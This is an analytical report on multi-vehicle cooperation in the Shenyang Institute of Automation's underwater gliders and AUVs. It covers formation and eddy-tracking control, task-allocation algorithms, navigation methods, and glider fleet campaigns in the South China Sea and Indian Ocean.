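# Multi-vehicle cooperation and autonomy in the marine robotics research of the Shenyang Institute of Automation

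## The institute, its vehicles and why cooperation under water is hard

The Shenyang Institute of Automation (SIA) is a robotics and automation institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), China's main state research organisation. It builds machines for factories, space and the sea. Its marine engineers work mostly on robots without a pilot, and two kinds matter here. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries out a mission under its own power, with no cable to the surface. An underwater glider is slower. It sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn that vertical movement into forward travel. SIA's gliders are called Sea-Wing, or Haiyi in Chinese.

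SIA also publishes on how several such vehicles can work together. Cooperation is useful mainly because the sea is large and the robots are slow. Mesoscale eddies, for example, are rotating bodies of water tens to hundreds of kilometres across that drift for weeks or months. *Adaptive Network Design for Multiple Gliders Observation of Mesoscale Eddy* (2022), from the Ocean University of China, reports an average eddy radius of 71 km and an average drift of 7.3 km a day in a year of model data for the South China Sea. A glider covers about 30 km a day, so it needs nearly five days to cross an average eddy, which moves about 35 km in that time. Several gliders can sample different parts of the eddy at once. *Control of Marine Robots in the Era of Data-Driven Intelligence* (2025), a review of the wider field, also gives robustness and scalability as reasons to use groups.

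Cooperation and autonomy are separate. A vehicle can steer around a rock without human help and still exchange no information with the vehicle beside it. A dozen gliders can hold formation because one computer on land sends each a heading.

### SIA's marine departments and laboratories

The Shenyang Institute of Automation (SIA) dates from 1958 and employs more than 1,400 people. Its 2026 budget, *2026年预算*, lists twelve research departments, four with marine names. The budget totals about 3.2 billion yuan, of which two-thirds is income from the institute's own professional activities and about a sixth is the year's general state appropriation.

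The Marine Robotics Department traces its work to the late 1970s. One of its early underwater robots, Hairen-1, made its first voyage at Lüshun harbour on 12 December 1985, according to *Robust Object Detection of Underwater Robot based on Domain Generalization* (2025). The department's page on the Shenyang Institute of Automation's site, *水下机器人研究室*, reports a staff of more than ninety and work that includes AUVs, cable-controlled robots, manipulator arms and the control systems of crewed submersibles.

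The Center of Marine Information Technology and Engineering works on some of the same topics. It develops AUVs from portable to very large, along with unmanned boats and seabed observation systems. The Shenyang Institute of Automation's page on the centre, *海洋信息技术装备中心*, lists cooperative control and swarm intelligence among its research topics. Much less is public about the Center for Innovation Marine Robotics. That English name comes from an organisation chart of the institute that does not describe the centre's projects, and the Chinese name translates more naturally as a centre for frontier technology in marine robots. The fourth unit is the Oceanic Underwater Robot Technology and Engineering Department.

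SIA's papers more often carry another name, the State Key Laboratory of Robotics. Feng, Li and Xu (2011) give it as their affiliation in *下一代海洋机器人*, an overview of marine robots, and Jiancheng Yu, an SIA co-author of work on Sea-Wing data, was still listed under it in 2020. SIA's 2026 budget and its accounts for 2025 (*2025年度部门决算*) instead name the National Key Laboratory of Robotics and Intelligent Systems. This is probably the older laboratory under a new name, but SIA does not say so in either document.

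SIA may also host a CAS key laboratory of marine robotics, but this is unconfirmed. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *机器人学国家重点实验室* (December 2017) lists two CAS key laboratories at SIA, for opto-electronic information processing and networked control systems, neither of which is marine. SIA's 2026 budget leaves the possibility open because it names only four of the "more than ten" national and provincial platforms that SIA hosts. The similarly named laboratory in Harbin Engineering University's *National Key Laboratory for Intelligent Marine Vehicle Technology Established* (2024) belongs to that university, not SIA.

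### How a glider travels, and how an AUV differs

A glider starts its dive at the surface, with a satellite position and a set of instructions. A small pump or piston reduces its buoyancy, and it begins to sink. Water flowing over the wings produces lift, which pushes the vehicle forward as it descends. Some gliders steer by shifting an internal weight to bank and turn, while others move a rudder. At a set depth the glider increases its buoyancy and climbs, still moving forward, so its path looks like the teeth of a saw. Its sensors record temperature, salinity and other quantities on the way. A set of these measurements over a range of depths is called a profile.

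Back at the surface, the glider takes a GPS fix and makes a satellite call. *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet* (Leonard, Paley and colleagues, 2010) describes the exchange for two American models. The glider sends its profiles, position, status and an estimate of the current, and the shore station can reply with new instructions before the glider dives again.

*Real-time quality control of data from Sea-Wing underwater glider* (Liu, Xu and Yu, 2020) gives timings from eight gliders that worked in the South China Sea between 2014 and 2016. The model rated to 1,000 m took an average of 1.85 hours to reach that depth and 1.49 hours to return to the surface. At its forward speed of about 0.3 metres a second, it would travel about 3.6 km on each full dive. For more than three hours at a time, then, nobody on shore can contact the vehicle or see where it is. Meanwhile the glider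 holds a heading and turns upward at a set depth, but controls little else. Where it goes next is normally decided outside the vehicle.

An AUV has thrusters, which let it hold a course, follow the seabed or hover, but they use a lot of energy. The 1,000 m Sea-Wing glider can stay out for up to five months, whereas *我国深海自主水下机器人的研究现状* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a review of Chinese deep-sea AUVs by SIA engineers, gives an endurance of 30 hours for two of the institute's main vehicles. Most Chinese deep-sea AUVs sink to the bottom with their motors off to save power.

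The AUV makes more of its own decisions, however, because it works close to obstacles. SIA's Tansuo 4500, an AUV for depths to 4,500 m, carries a forward-looking sonar. Working autonomously and without other vehicles, the vehicle rates the complexity of the terrain and the danger of collision, switches to an avoidance mode when both are high, and returns to its survey once the ground ahead is clear.

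### From the 2005 prototype to a family of vehicles

Chinese work on gliders began in 2003, and SIA completed the first Sea-Wing prototype in 2005. A sea trial near the Dongsha Islands followed in 2012. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *The underwater Glider Developed by SIA Accomplishes Sea Test* (2012) describes how the glider completed several cycles of observation in strong currents, then sent its position by satellite and was picked up by the research ship Shiyan-1. The announcement gives no figures for the currents or for how closely the glider kept to its route.

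By 2020 the family had three models, for depths of 1,000, 4,500 and 7,000 m. Liu and his co-authors describe the 1,000 m model as the most widely used. It weighs about 65 kg, measures about 2 m and can cover 3,000 km on one deployment. Over five months, that averages roughly 20 km a day, somewhat less than its speed through the water would suggest.

SIA's deep-sea AUVs date back to the Explorer of the mid-1990s, which could reach 1,000 m, and the CR-01, a joint project with Russia that could reach 6,000 m. The later Qianlong series searches for seabed minerals. Qianlong-1 first surveyed a field of metal-rich nodules in the Pacific in September 2013, and Qianlong-2 found signs of hot springs on a ridge in the south-west Indian Ocean in December 2015. The Qianlong team won the Chinese Academy of Sciences' 2021 Science and Technology Promotion and Development Prize.

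SIA also has a long-range series, which it claims can run continuously for several tens of hours and travel about a thousand kilometres. Covering that distance in even 99 hours would require a high average speed, above 10 km an hour, so the two figures may describe different vehicles.

### Position, messages and currents

Robots on land or in the air can usually rely on satellite positioning and radio. Sea water absorbs both kinds of signal close to the surface, so a submerged vehicle can use neither.

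A glider estimates its position by dead reckoning from its attitude, its rate of descent or climb, and the time elapsed. Leonard and her co-authors put the error at 10 to 20 per cent of the distance travelled. If the same range holds for Sea-Wing, a 3.6 km dive ends with an uncertainty of roughly 360 to 720 m. The next GPS fix removes the error, but a deep-sea AUV cannot keep coming up for one. It combines motion sensors with sound signals instead, so its accuracy depends on equipment that people bring to the site, either beacons on the seabed or a compact array that is usually on the ship. Li and colleagues report that Qianlong-1, using seabed beacons, achieved an accuracy better than 2.63 m relative to the beacons. The ship-based method is less exact, but the crew does not have to lay and survey beacons.

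Submerged vehicles also rely mainly on sound to exchange messages over any distance. Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message and its reply between vehicles 10 km apart spend more than 13 seconds in transit. Echoes overlap the original signal, some frequencies fade, the usable band is narrow and errors are frequent. According to the SIA review, there was limited room to improve either range or data rate. The review favoured relays, with gliders or AUVs passing messages under water, buoys or unmanned boats at the surface, and drones or satellites above. SIA ran a joint sea-and-air demonstration in June 2017 that, according to the review, showed the idea to be feasible, though the review gives no measurements.

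Currents also push gliders off course. A glider travels 30 km a day, or about 0.35 metres a second. Currents that strong are common around energetic eddies, and a glider heading into one makes no headway. The usual remedy is to estimate the current from the glider's position error. The Ocean University of China team compares where a glider surfaced with where it should have surfaced, and divides the difference by the time under water to get the average current. A glider that surfaces 3 km off target after six hours has met a current of about 0.14 metres a second, and can adjust its next heading to compensate. The method assumes that the current will be similar over the next six hours. In a field trial, a single glider, not an SIA model, followed an arc and ended near its target.

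These problems compound in a group. Each vehicle's estimate of its own position is uncertain, its last report about its neighbours may be hours old, and the current may be pushing them in different directions.

### Four degrees of cooperation

Papers and press releases apply words such as "cooperative", "networked" and "cluster" to very different arrangements. Four of them need separate names.

*Vehicles deployed together* share a ship, an area or a scientific purpose, but each follows its own plan. In July 2017 the research ship Kexue deployed the Tansuo 4500 AUV and a cable-controlled robot at the same site in the South China Sea. The AUV surveyed the seabed while scientists took samples with the other robot's arm. Later the scientists steered the AUV alongside, where they could watch it work through the other robot's camera. People on board coordinated the two vehicles. The SIA review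 describes this as China's first joint operation of an AUV and a cable-controlled robot.

In *a fleet directed from shore*, a planner on land or on a ship, either a person or a program, receives the reported positions of all the vehicles and sends each one its orders when it surfaces. Such a fleet can respond quickly to new data and may use sophisticated software, but the planner, rather than the vehicles, makes the decisions about the group.

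*A fleet with shared automatic control* follows a common rule that adjusts each vehicle's course to the movements of the others, so nobody has to work out every order by hand. The model for this is an experiment off Monterey Bay, California, in August 2006. Leonard and her co-authors operated ten gliders in a 22 by 40 km area and coordinated six of them automatically for 24 consecutive days.

The spacing mattered because measurements close together partly repeat one another. The team assumed that the correlation between two readings falls as exp(−*d*/22 − *t*/2.2), where *d* is the distance between them in kilometres and *t* the time in days. Two simultaneous readings 5 km apart then have a correlation of about 0.8, so the second adds little. At 22 km the correlation is 0.37. In a 2003 experiment, strong currents had pushed uncoordinated gliders together, making their data less valuable.

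The 2006 gliders moved around closed tracks, and the control rule set each one's course from the relative position and direction of its neighbours, without a leader or timetable. When a current slowed one glider, it cut inside the curve to make up distance, while its neighbour swung wide to avoid overtaking. A team of scientists supervised the gliders and adjusted the patterns from time to time as ocean conditions and the number of working gliders changed. Communications were less distributed than the control rule, since coordination depended on each glider's satellite telephone link to a shore station.

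The members of a *swarm* coordinate through their own local decisions and messages, with no central controller directing each one. The difference from the other arrangements would show if the shore link failed. A swarm would keep coordinating, while vehicles that were merely deployed together would continue with their separate plans. A fleet directed from shore would keep following orders that grew steadily more out of date, and gliders coordinated as in Monterey Bay would lose their spacing.

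To do that under water, its members would have to share information over weak acoustic links, correct one another's positions, reassign tasks as conditions change, and hold or alter a formation. In 2018, Li and colleagues described all four as technology still to be developed, and judged that the swarm methods then used on land could not cope with deep-sea communications.

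## Coordination, navigation and path planning: methods and simulations

SIA's engineers have published methods for several jobs that a group of vehicles has to do, such as holding a formation and dividing up tasks. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulation, though two of the papers also report physical experiments.

### Holding a formation around an eddy

To map an eddy, oceanographers may want gliders to circle it at set distances from the centre and with a set spacing, but the centre moves. *The Cooperative Control Strategy for Underwater Gliders in Ocean Mesoscale Eddies Observation* (2018) describes a control method for this task.

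The method describes each glider's position by its distance from the eddy's centre and its angle around it. A few numbers then define the whole formation. For example, three evenly spaced gliders are 120 degrees apart wherever the eddy moves. An energy function, unrelated to battery energy, combines the gliders' deviations from the desired distances and angles into a single number. The heading law minimises the function's derivative, which means choosing the heading that reduces the deviations fastest. Heading is the natural variable to control because a glider has little control over its speed.

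A simplified example uses an energy function that is not the paper's own. Suppose a glider is 3 km outside its circle and 4 km behind its place along it, and let the energy be the sum of the squares of these two distances, 9 + 16 = 25. Travelling 1 km straight towards the circle lowers the energy to 20, and travelling 1 km forward, parallel to the circle, lowers it to 18. Travelling 1 km diagonally, with three parts inward to four parts along, lowers it to 16, the lowest of any heading. The glider therefore corrects both errors at once and gives more weight to the larger one.

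In the simulations, the gliders followed circles of different radii and kept their formation, whether the eddy's centre moved at a constant or a varying velocity. No sea trial of the method has been reported. The method needs the positions of the eddy's centre and of the other gliders, which a submerged glider cannot observe. In practice a computer on shore would probably have to supply them, which would make the gliders a fleet under shared automatic control rather than a swarm.

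The paper may not be SIA's own work. It appeared in *Robot*, an SIA journal that also publishes research from other institutions. However, its subject is very close to that of two eddy-tracking papers with SIA co-authors.

### Following an eddy as it drifts

An ordinary path-following controller keeps a vehicle on a line fixed on the map, but a line through the centre of a drifting eddy moves with the eddy, so the controller needs a prediction of where the centre will be. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking control of underwater gliders in ocean mesoscale eddies observation task*, treated the eddy as an object with inertia and used a Kalman filter to predict its next position from its recent movement. They chose sampling paths with a cost function based on what marine scientists wanted to measure, and tested the system in simulation.

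A Kalman filter alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts where the eddy's centre will be, using a model of how eddies move. When a new observation arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the observation, and moves it further when the observation is more reliable than the prediction.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared two models of an eddy's motion in *Tracking moving mesoscale eddies with underwater gliders under autonomous prediction and control*. If an eddy's centre is now at *x*, the constant-velocity model puts it at *x* + *vt* after time *t*, and the constant-acceleration model at *x* + *vt* + ½*at*². The team fitted both models to records of past eddies and used satellite data to update the filter. The constant-velocity model proved better for steering gliders, probably because an error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the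 square of time. An acceleration error of 1 km per day per day puts the forecast 4.5 km out after three days.

The heading rule then keeps the glider on a straight path relative to the predicted centre. If a glider makes 30 km a day and crosses an eddy drifting sideways at 5 km a day, it must also move sideways at 5 km a day to stay on its line. Ignoring all other currents, it has to turn its heading in the direction of the drift by arcsin(5/30), about 9.6 degrees. Its progress along the line falls slightly, to √(30² − 5²), or about 29.6 km a day. Without the correction, it would be 25 km off the line after five days, more than a third of the radius of an average South China Sea eddy.

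The real task is harder because the eddy also rotates. On a line through the centre, the rotating water pushes the glider to one side during the first half of the crossing and to the other side during the second half. This push can be much stronger than the drift, and is sometimes too strong for any heading to correct.

Zhao and colleagues judged their method's tracking error acceptable in both simulation and field experiments, which makes it the best-supported of the eddy methods. They describe the gliders as following the path "autonomously", but the filter depends on satellite data, which can reach a glider only at the surface. A program on shore, rather than the gliders themselves, may well have made the decisions in place of a human pilot.

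### Assigning AUVs to positions

In *Assign multiple AUVs to form a row efficiently*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2020) studied which AUV should take which position in a row, a formation that they say saves energy and improves detection. This is an assignment problem. The input is a cost matrix, a table of the time each AUV would need to reach each position, and the aim is to give each AUV one position while minimizing the sum of these times.

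Matching the nearest pair first can give a poor result. The following distances are an illustration, with distance standing in for time:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUV A | 1 km | 2 km |
| AUV B | 2 km | 6 km |

The nearest pair is A and slot 1. If A goes there, B has to travel 6 km to slot 2, and the total is 7 km. If A takes slot 2 and B takes slot 1, each travels 2 km and the total is 4 km. The row is also complete much sooner, because neither vehicle travels more than 2 km.

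There are only two ways to assign two vehicles, but more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten. The Hungarian method, the standard exact technique, avoids checking them all by creating zeros in the table. It first subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, which leaves 0 and 1 for A and 0 and 4 for B. It then does the same for each column, which leaves 0 and 0 for A and 0 and 3 for B. These subtractions do not change which assignment is best, because every assignment uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so all the totals fall by the same amount. Finally, the method finds zeros that share no row or column. Here, those zeros assign A to slot 2 and B to slot 1, the 4 km solution.

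Larger tables often need more work before they contain enough suitable zeros. Zhang and colleagues kept the general approach but added steps that create more zeros, then used a tree search that accounts for the zeros' positions. Their method was more efficient than the Hungarian method in simulation, and its assignments were accurate in experiments.

They argued that the Hungarian method takes too long because an AUV has limited computing power and currents keep disturbing its path. This is not very convincing for a small group, since an ordinary modern processor solves a ten-vehicle problem in well under a second. A faster method would matter mainly for weak onboard computers or very large groups. The travel times are probably the greater difficulty, because if the current changes, even an exact method will find the best assignment for outdated times.

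The calculation also needs every vehicle's travel times in one place. *Assigning Multiple AUVs to Form Arrays Under Communication Range Limitations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended the work from rows to arrays and to vehicles with limited communication range. In the two-vehicle illustration, if A cannot receive data from B, it has no basis for giving up the nearer slot, so it takes slot 1 and the group ends up with the 7 km solution. Jiancheng Yu of SIA is a co-author of both assignment papers, but some of the other authors may work elsewhere.

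Once the vehicles are in formation, they have to hold it, often with very little information about one another. An AUV can measure its distance to a neighbour, from the travel time of a sound signal, more easily than the neighbour's direction. In *An Elasticity Inspired method for multi-AUVs formation control using range-only measurements*, Xu and Li (2014), both from SIA, present a formation controller that uses only these distances. The title suggests a comparison with springs, which pull when vehicles are too far apart and push when they are too close. However, the distances between three vehicles determine only the shape of their triangle, not which way it points or whether it is a mirror image.

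### Sharing out tasks when messages go missing

In 2018, SIA engineers listed reassigning tasks within a group among the techniques still to be developed. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Multiple AUVs Under Weak Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2026), a simulation study from SIA, addresses this problem. Its affiliations also include a Key Laboratory of Marine Robotics in Shenyang, which the paper does not link to CAS.

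The study uses the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), a decentralised auction. Each AUV builds an ordered list of tasks, adding whichever is worth most given its existing plan, and sends its bid for each task to neighbours within range. The highest bidder keeps the task. The others drop it and any tasks they added after it, because the value of those later tasks depended on a route that included it. The vehicles repeat this until the bids stop changing.

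Each vehicle decides for itself using its own data and its neighbours' messages, so this is the SIA method closest to a swarm. The inputs are each task's location and reward, plus any bids received, and the output is a list of tasks for each vehicle. When new tasks appear during the mission, nearby AUVs start a new round of bidding.

The predefined simulations range from three AUVs with six tasks to eight AUVs with twenty. The vehicles cruise at 1.5 m/s, have a minimum turning radius of 5 m and spend 60 seconds on each task. Each simulation is limited to one hour of simulated time. Five sets of communication conditions are used, from a fully connected network to one with short range and heavy message loss.

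CBBA's results stayed close to optimal in good and moderate conditions but deteriorated sharply once connections became intermittent. The network fragmented, updates arrived late, and several vehicles could claim the same task, so some tasks were done twice. The simulator also checks for "false convergence", where the auction appears settled although the vehicles still hold conflicting assignments. To find where coordination breaks down, the study varied communication range and message loss together and tracked the share of the fleet in the largest connected group.

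The proposed remedy is local negotiation. When several AUVs approach the same task, each treating it as its own, they negotiate at close range, where communication is easier. The closest one does the task and the others leave. In the simulations, this significantly reduced conflicts and raised the number of completed tasks under the worst conditions. However, it cannot recover the time the other vehicles spent getting there, which is a real drawback under water.

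The result is useful partly because it shows where the algorithm fails. However, the simulation's equations of motion do not include ocean currents, so a vehicle that sets a course towards a task travels in that direction.

### What a single vehicle can work out for itself

To cooperate, each vehicle needs to know roughly where it is. In *Model-Aided Localization and Navigation for Underwater Gliders Using Single-Beacon Travel-Time Differences*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2020) developed a way for a Sea-Wing glider to use a hydrophone and one fixed sound beacon to improve its position estimate during a dive. The authors give SIA as their main affiliation.

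The glider starts with a model of its motion. A glider slides slightly as it moves through the water, so it does not travel exactly where its nose points. Simple dead reckoning ignores this slip. The improved model estimates it from the pitch and rudder angles, then adds the average current measured on the previous dive.

The beacon provides the correction by sending a signal at regular intervals, for example every 10 seconds. If two signals reach the glider 10.002 seconds apart, the second travelled for 0.002 seconds longer. At a sound speed of 1,500 m/s, this means the glider has moved 3 m further from the beacon. The clocks on the glider and the beacon need not agree, since only the difference between arrival times matters. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear problems, combines these changes in distance with the motion model to estimate the glider's horizontal position.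 The gliders only receive signals, so in principle one beacon could serve a whole fleet without adding to the acoustic traffic.

The gain during the dive was modest. In Sun and colleagues' most detailed example, the error at the point of resurfacing fell from 800 m to 630 m. A second technique, called smoothing, did better, reducing the error at the deepest point of the dive from 211.4 m to 114.1 m. Because smoothing needs the GPS fix that the glider obtains after surfacing, it cannot help the glider steer on that dive, but it can show scientists more precisely where the glider took its measurements.

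The test was a simulation that used some real data. The angles and depths for the first of 16 dives came from a South China Sea experiment, and the team adapted them for the other 15. The currents came from an ocean model and the sound signals from an acoustic simulator. The team also used its own motion model to generate the "true" path that the method had to recover, so the test included errors in the current but hardly any in the model of the glider. When the current estimate was perfect, the motion model was always within 100 m, even without the beacon. A real glider would be harder to predict if its wing were fouled or the model's drag coefficient were slightly wrong.

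A vehicle's fastest route depends on currents it has not yet met. In *A path planning strategy for marine vehicles based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Sang, Tian and colleagues, again including Yu, combined route planning with a forecast of changing currents learned from data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions in a simulated environment and learns which ones earn the highest reward. For a marine vehicle, the inputs would typically be its position, its destination and the predicted currents, and the output would be its next heading. The reward might favour short travel times or low energy use. The program can do most of its learning on shore, and the vehicle can then apply the finished rule with much less computing. The quality of its choices still depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

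Adaptive sampling needs less outside information. Exaly's *Jiancheng Yu* (2024), a list of Yu's publications, includes a 2021 paper on using an AUV to sample the thermocline, the layer where temperature changes fastest with depth. An AUV can find this layer with its own temperature and depth sensors and turn back after passing through it. Suppose the thermocline lies between 40 and 80 m. An AUV that moves up and down between the surface and 200 m spends a fifth of its vertical travel in the layer. If it turns at 30 and 90 m instead, the share rises to two-thirds. The vehicle could decide when to turn without a message from shore or another vehicle.

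### What the simulations leave out

Lost and late messages are the most obvious omission. The eddy formation law uses the other gliders' positions, which can be a whole dive out of date, or more if a satellite call fails. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Multiple AUVs Under Weak Underwater Acoustic Communication* suggests that a method can work almost perfectly with some message loss and then fail once the network splits. Success under good communications is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform under bad ones.

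Wrong current estimates also do a lot of harm. In the localisation study, with a typical error of 0.05 metres a second in the average current, 62 per cent of the smoothed position estimates were within 100 m of the true position. With an error of 0.2 metres a second, only 22 per cent were, and 30 per cent were at least 500 m out. Eddy tracking has the same weakness. If the forecast drift is wrong by 2 km a day, a glider that follows its heading rule perfectly will still be about 10 km off its line after five days.

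Vehicle failures are hard to handle under water because a vehicle that stops reporting may just be out of range, whereas a robot that goes silent on land has often broken down. If the other vehicles take over its work too soon, they may duplicate it, and if they wait, the work may not get done. This problem does not arise in assignment methods that start with a complete table of working vehicles.

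A tested control rule can still need human help at sea. During the 24-day Monterey Bay experiment, according to *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026), the six coordinated gliders covered 3,270 km, and human pilots intervened 14 times, or about once every 41 hours, to adjust the gliders' patterns of movement in response to ocean forecasts.

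## What glider fleets did at sea

Oceanographers have used groups of ten or more SIA gliders since at least 2017 to map eddies, improve forecasts and sample the water beneath typhoons. Their papers contain far more about the ocean than about who steered the vehicles.

### Twelve gliders in one eddy

A month-long experiment with 12 Sea-Wing gliders began in the northern South China Sea on 14 July 2017. Nine dived to 1,000 m and three to 300 m. The scientists also dropped 62 expendable probes over a wider area from their ship, the Kexue. The probes measured temperature and salinity as they sank.

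In *Field-observation for an anticyclonic mesoscale eddy*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2018) report 3,720 glider profiles, on average 2.1 km apart. Each glider made one every 2.4 hours for 31 days.

The eddy was anticyclonic (clockwise in the northern hemisphere), with a radius of about 80 km at the surface, and it extended below 1,000 m, deeper than the gliders could dive. At a depth of about 120 m, the water was up to 3.5°C warmer and 0.4 psu saltier than the July average. (One psu, or practical salinity unit, is roughly a gram of salt per kilogram of water.) The probes recorded the 0.4 psu difference, while the gliders recorded a maximum of about 0.25 psu. The two instruments' readings also differed in colder, deeper water, where Shu and colleagues trusted the gliders more because a probe falls so fast that its salinity sensor may lag.

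The gliders' main advantage was that they stayed long enough to give three pictures of the eddy, each covering ten or eleven days, where a ship survey gives only one. The eddy had broken away from the Kuroshio, a strong warm current that flows north past Luzon and Taiwan. It ran into the underwater slope near Dongsha Island and stopped there for more than two weeks, while its long axis turned to line up with the slope. Then it moved south, weakening as it went.

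Shu and colleagues write that each glider "cruised repeatedly along a path", but they do not say who chose the paths or how often the gliders received new orders. Fixed paths would have worked well, because the eddy hardly moved during the first two periods. In the third it drifted at about 4.2 cm a second (3.6 km a day), or 40 km over eleven days, which is half the eddy's radius. Gliders on unchanged tracks would still have crossed it, though the resulting map would blur its position.

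A China Daily report from the time, *12 underwater gliders sending science data from South China Sea*, describes the fleet as the largest group of gliders to observe the region simultaneously. It also calls the data "real-time", which must mean that each glider sent its data soon after surfacing.

A second experiment, easily confused with this one, also used 12 gliders to map an anticyclonic eddy in the northern South China Sea in August 2017. That eddy also probably came from the Kuroshio. But *Constructing the Three-Dimensional Structure of an Anticyclonic Eddy in the South China Sea* (2019) identifies the gliders as Petrels, a model from Tianjin University, so the results are not part of SIA's record. The eddy's largest salinity anomaly was about 0.8 psu, at a depth of about 50 m.

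### "Cooperative observation" in the Indian Ocean

Twelve Sea-Wing gliders also took part in an Indian Ocean expedition that ended on 12 March 2020, when the research ship Xiangyanghong 06 returned to Zhoushan. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Underwater Gliders Complete Observation in Indian Ocean* (2020), the gliders travelled a combined distance of more than 12,000 km and made more than 3,400 profiles of temperature, salinity, turbidity and oxygen. The Academy called the deployment the longest and largest use of Chinese gliders in that ocean.

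On average, each of the twelve gliders covered about 1,000 km and made about 280 profiles, one every 3.5 km. At 20 to 30 km a day, that distance would take five to seven weeks. A Sea-Wing moves about 3.6 km forward in a full dive to 1,000 m, so a glider that dived repeatedly would produce almost the same spacing if each dive counted as one profile. The gliders could therefore have produced these totals without ever adjusting to one another.

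The Academy nevertheless describes the work as "cooperative observation in a designated sea area", which implies that people chose the area beforehand. The announcement gives no details of messages between gliders, their spacing or any program that coordinated them, so "cooperative" may mean only that 12 vehicles shared a task.

The word "autonomous" also needs care, because Liu and colleagues describe gliders as designed to dive autonomously and return to the surface "along a predetermined path".

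### Nine years of campaigns

*A high-resolution temperature–salinity dataset observed by autonomous underwater vehicles* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection, which combines data from 11 campaigns in the South China Sea between 2014 and 2022. The campaigns used 50 gliders and two AUVs, though the glider count may include some vehicles more than once because it adds up those used in each campaign. Of the 13,491 profiles, 262 failed quality checks, leaving 13,229.

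The gliders were a mixture of Sea-Wings and Petrels, and the dataset's summary table does not separate them. Other details allow a partial count:

| Campaign | Vehicles | Profiles kept | Evidence that they were SIA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2014 | 1 glider | 227 | The team's first paper names Sea-Wing |
| April–July 2015 | 3 gliders | 1,358 | A Sea-Wing was working in the area in May |
| July–Aug 2017 | 10 gliders | 2,902 | Dates and depths match the 12-glider experiment |
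| July–Sept 2019 | 17 gliders | 3,672 | Six serial numbers follow Sea-Wing's pattern |
| June–Aug 2020 | 12 gliders | 3,793 | None in the table |
| Four small campaigns, 2018–2022 | 7 gliders | 978 | None in the table |
| Two AUV campaigns, 2019 and 2021 | 2 AUVs | 299 | Both used the Sea-Whale 2000, an SIA design |

The 2014, 2017 and AUV campaigns are the clearest cases and together account for 3,428 profiles, about a quarter of the total. If every glider in the 2015 and 2019 campaigns was also a Sea-Wing, SIA's share rises to nearly two-thirds.

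The 2017 row lists about 800 fewer profiles than Shu and colleagues do, and two fewer gliders, both of the 1,000 m type. The later dataset probably leaves these two gliders out, which would explain most of the gap in profiles, since each glider made roughly 300.

Qiu and colleagues used the three biggest campaigns to compare eddies at different ages. A young eddy in 2019 tilted towards the north-east with depth. The 2017 eddy, which was still developing, tilted eastward, and a dying one in 2020 leaned to the south-west between 500 m and the surface. No fleet followed a single eddy from birth to death, so this life cycle is assembled from three separate eddies.

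A Sea-Whale AUV came closer to doing so in 2021, when it crossed one eddy five times between 8 June and 26 July. It followed rectangular tracks, with about a week between crossings. The eddy shrank and cooled until early July, then recovered. This was impressive persistence for a propeller-driven vehicle, but the survey used only one.

The clearest division of labour was in 2017, when four gliders worked at the edge of the eddy. Three crossed the front, the boundary between two bodies of water, while the fourth travelled along it. Measurements in both directions let the scientists identify several kinds of instability in the water. The gliders had different roles rather than merely operating in the same area, but a scientist could have assigned those roles using a map, and the gliders would not have needed any information about one another.

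Qiu and colleagues also credit "synergistic UG/AUV coordination" (UG stands for underwater glider) for some of the finest sampling. But their table lists the AUV campaigns separately, with dates that overlap glider campaigns for only 17 days in nine years. Most of the coordination must have been among gliders, or between scientists planning successive campaigns.

They report that strong currents sometimes prevented gliders from following their "customized routes", and that bad weather made it difficult for the "piloting team" to launch and recover the vehicles. Customizing routes for a campaign suggests that people planned them, but it is unclear how often the team revised them during a campaign.

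### Better forecasts from glider data

In August 2018, 14 Sea-Wing gliders began work near the Xisha Islands, and oceanographers fed their profiles into a real-time forecast for the South China Sea. They used data assimilation, which corrects a model's starting conditions with measurements, much as a Kalman filter corrects a predicted position. When a glider's reading differs from the model, the system corrects the model's values both at that location and in the surrounding water.

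The team compared three versions of the forecast over about a month. The first used no measurements, and the second used long-term monthly averages from Argo floats, which drift with the currents and measure the water at intervals. The third used the same averages and added glider profiles every six hours. In forecasts one to five days ahead, the glider profiles reduced the remaining error between the surface and 1,000 m by 28 to 31 per cent for temperature and 19 to 36 per cent for salinity.

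This is strong evidence that the gliders were useful, but the team checked the forecasts against later profiles from the same gliders, so the improvement applies to the water around their tracks and may be smaller elsewhere. The team also left out satellite data and current Argo profiles to isolate the gliders' contribution. Gliders would add less to a forecast that already used those sources.

The 14 gliders supplied 819 profiles in about 33 days. If each had made one every four hours, they would have made nearly 2,800. The shortfall is probably because some gliders started late or stopped early, leaving fewer than 14 in the water, or because some of their data never reached the forecasters.

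In this experiment, the gliders supplied data to the model, but its forecasts were not used to direct them. With adaptive sampling, a planner would send a glider to measure the water where the forecast is most uncertain. The forecasters did not test this, and they left open how densely gliders should sample.

### Sixty-two gliders in a typhoon season

The largest SIA fleet with public figures also appears to be the most recent. From late May to early December 2024, 62 Sea-Wing gliders and two Sea-Whale AUVs collected more than 57,000 profiles in the South China Sea. *High-resolution dataset of 2024 typhoons in the northern South China Sea* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data from the passage of seven typhoons. Two of its authors are from SIA, and most, including Qi, work at the National University of Defense Technology or other institutions.

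During Typhoon Yinxing in November, 31 gliders made 2,267 profiles, and at least one came within 3.9 km of the storm's centre. Ships avoid such conditions, and satellites measure only the surface. The gliders recorded water turning colder and saltier as the storm drew up deeper water, and in other places a layer of fresh rainwater on the surface.

The "collaborative network" of gliders and AUVs in the paper's title was in practice a glider fleet, since the AUVs made only 13 of the 4,472 profiles that the team matched to typhoons.

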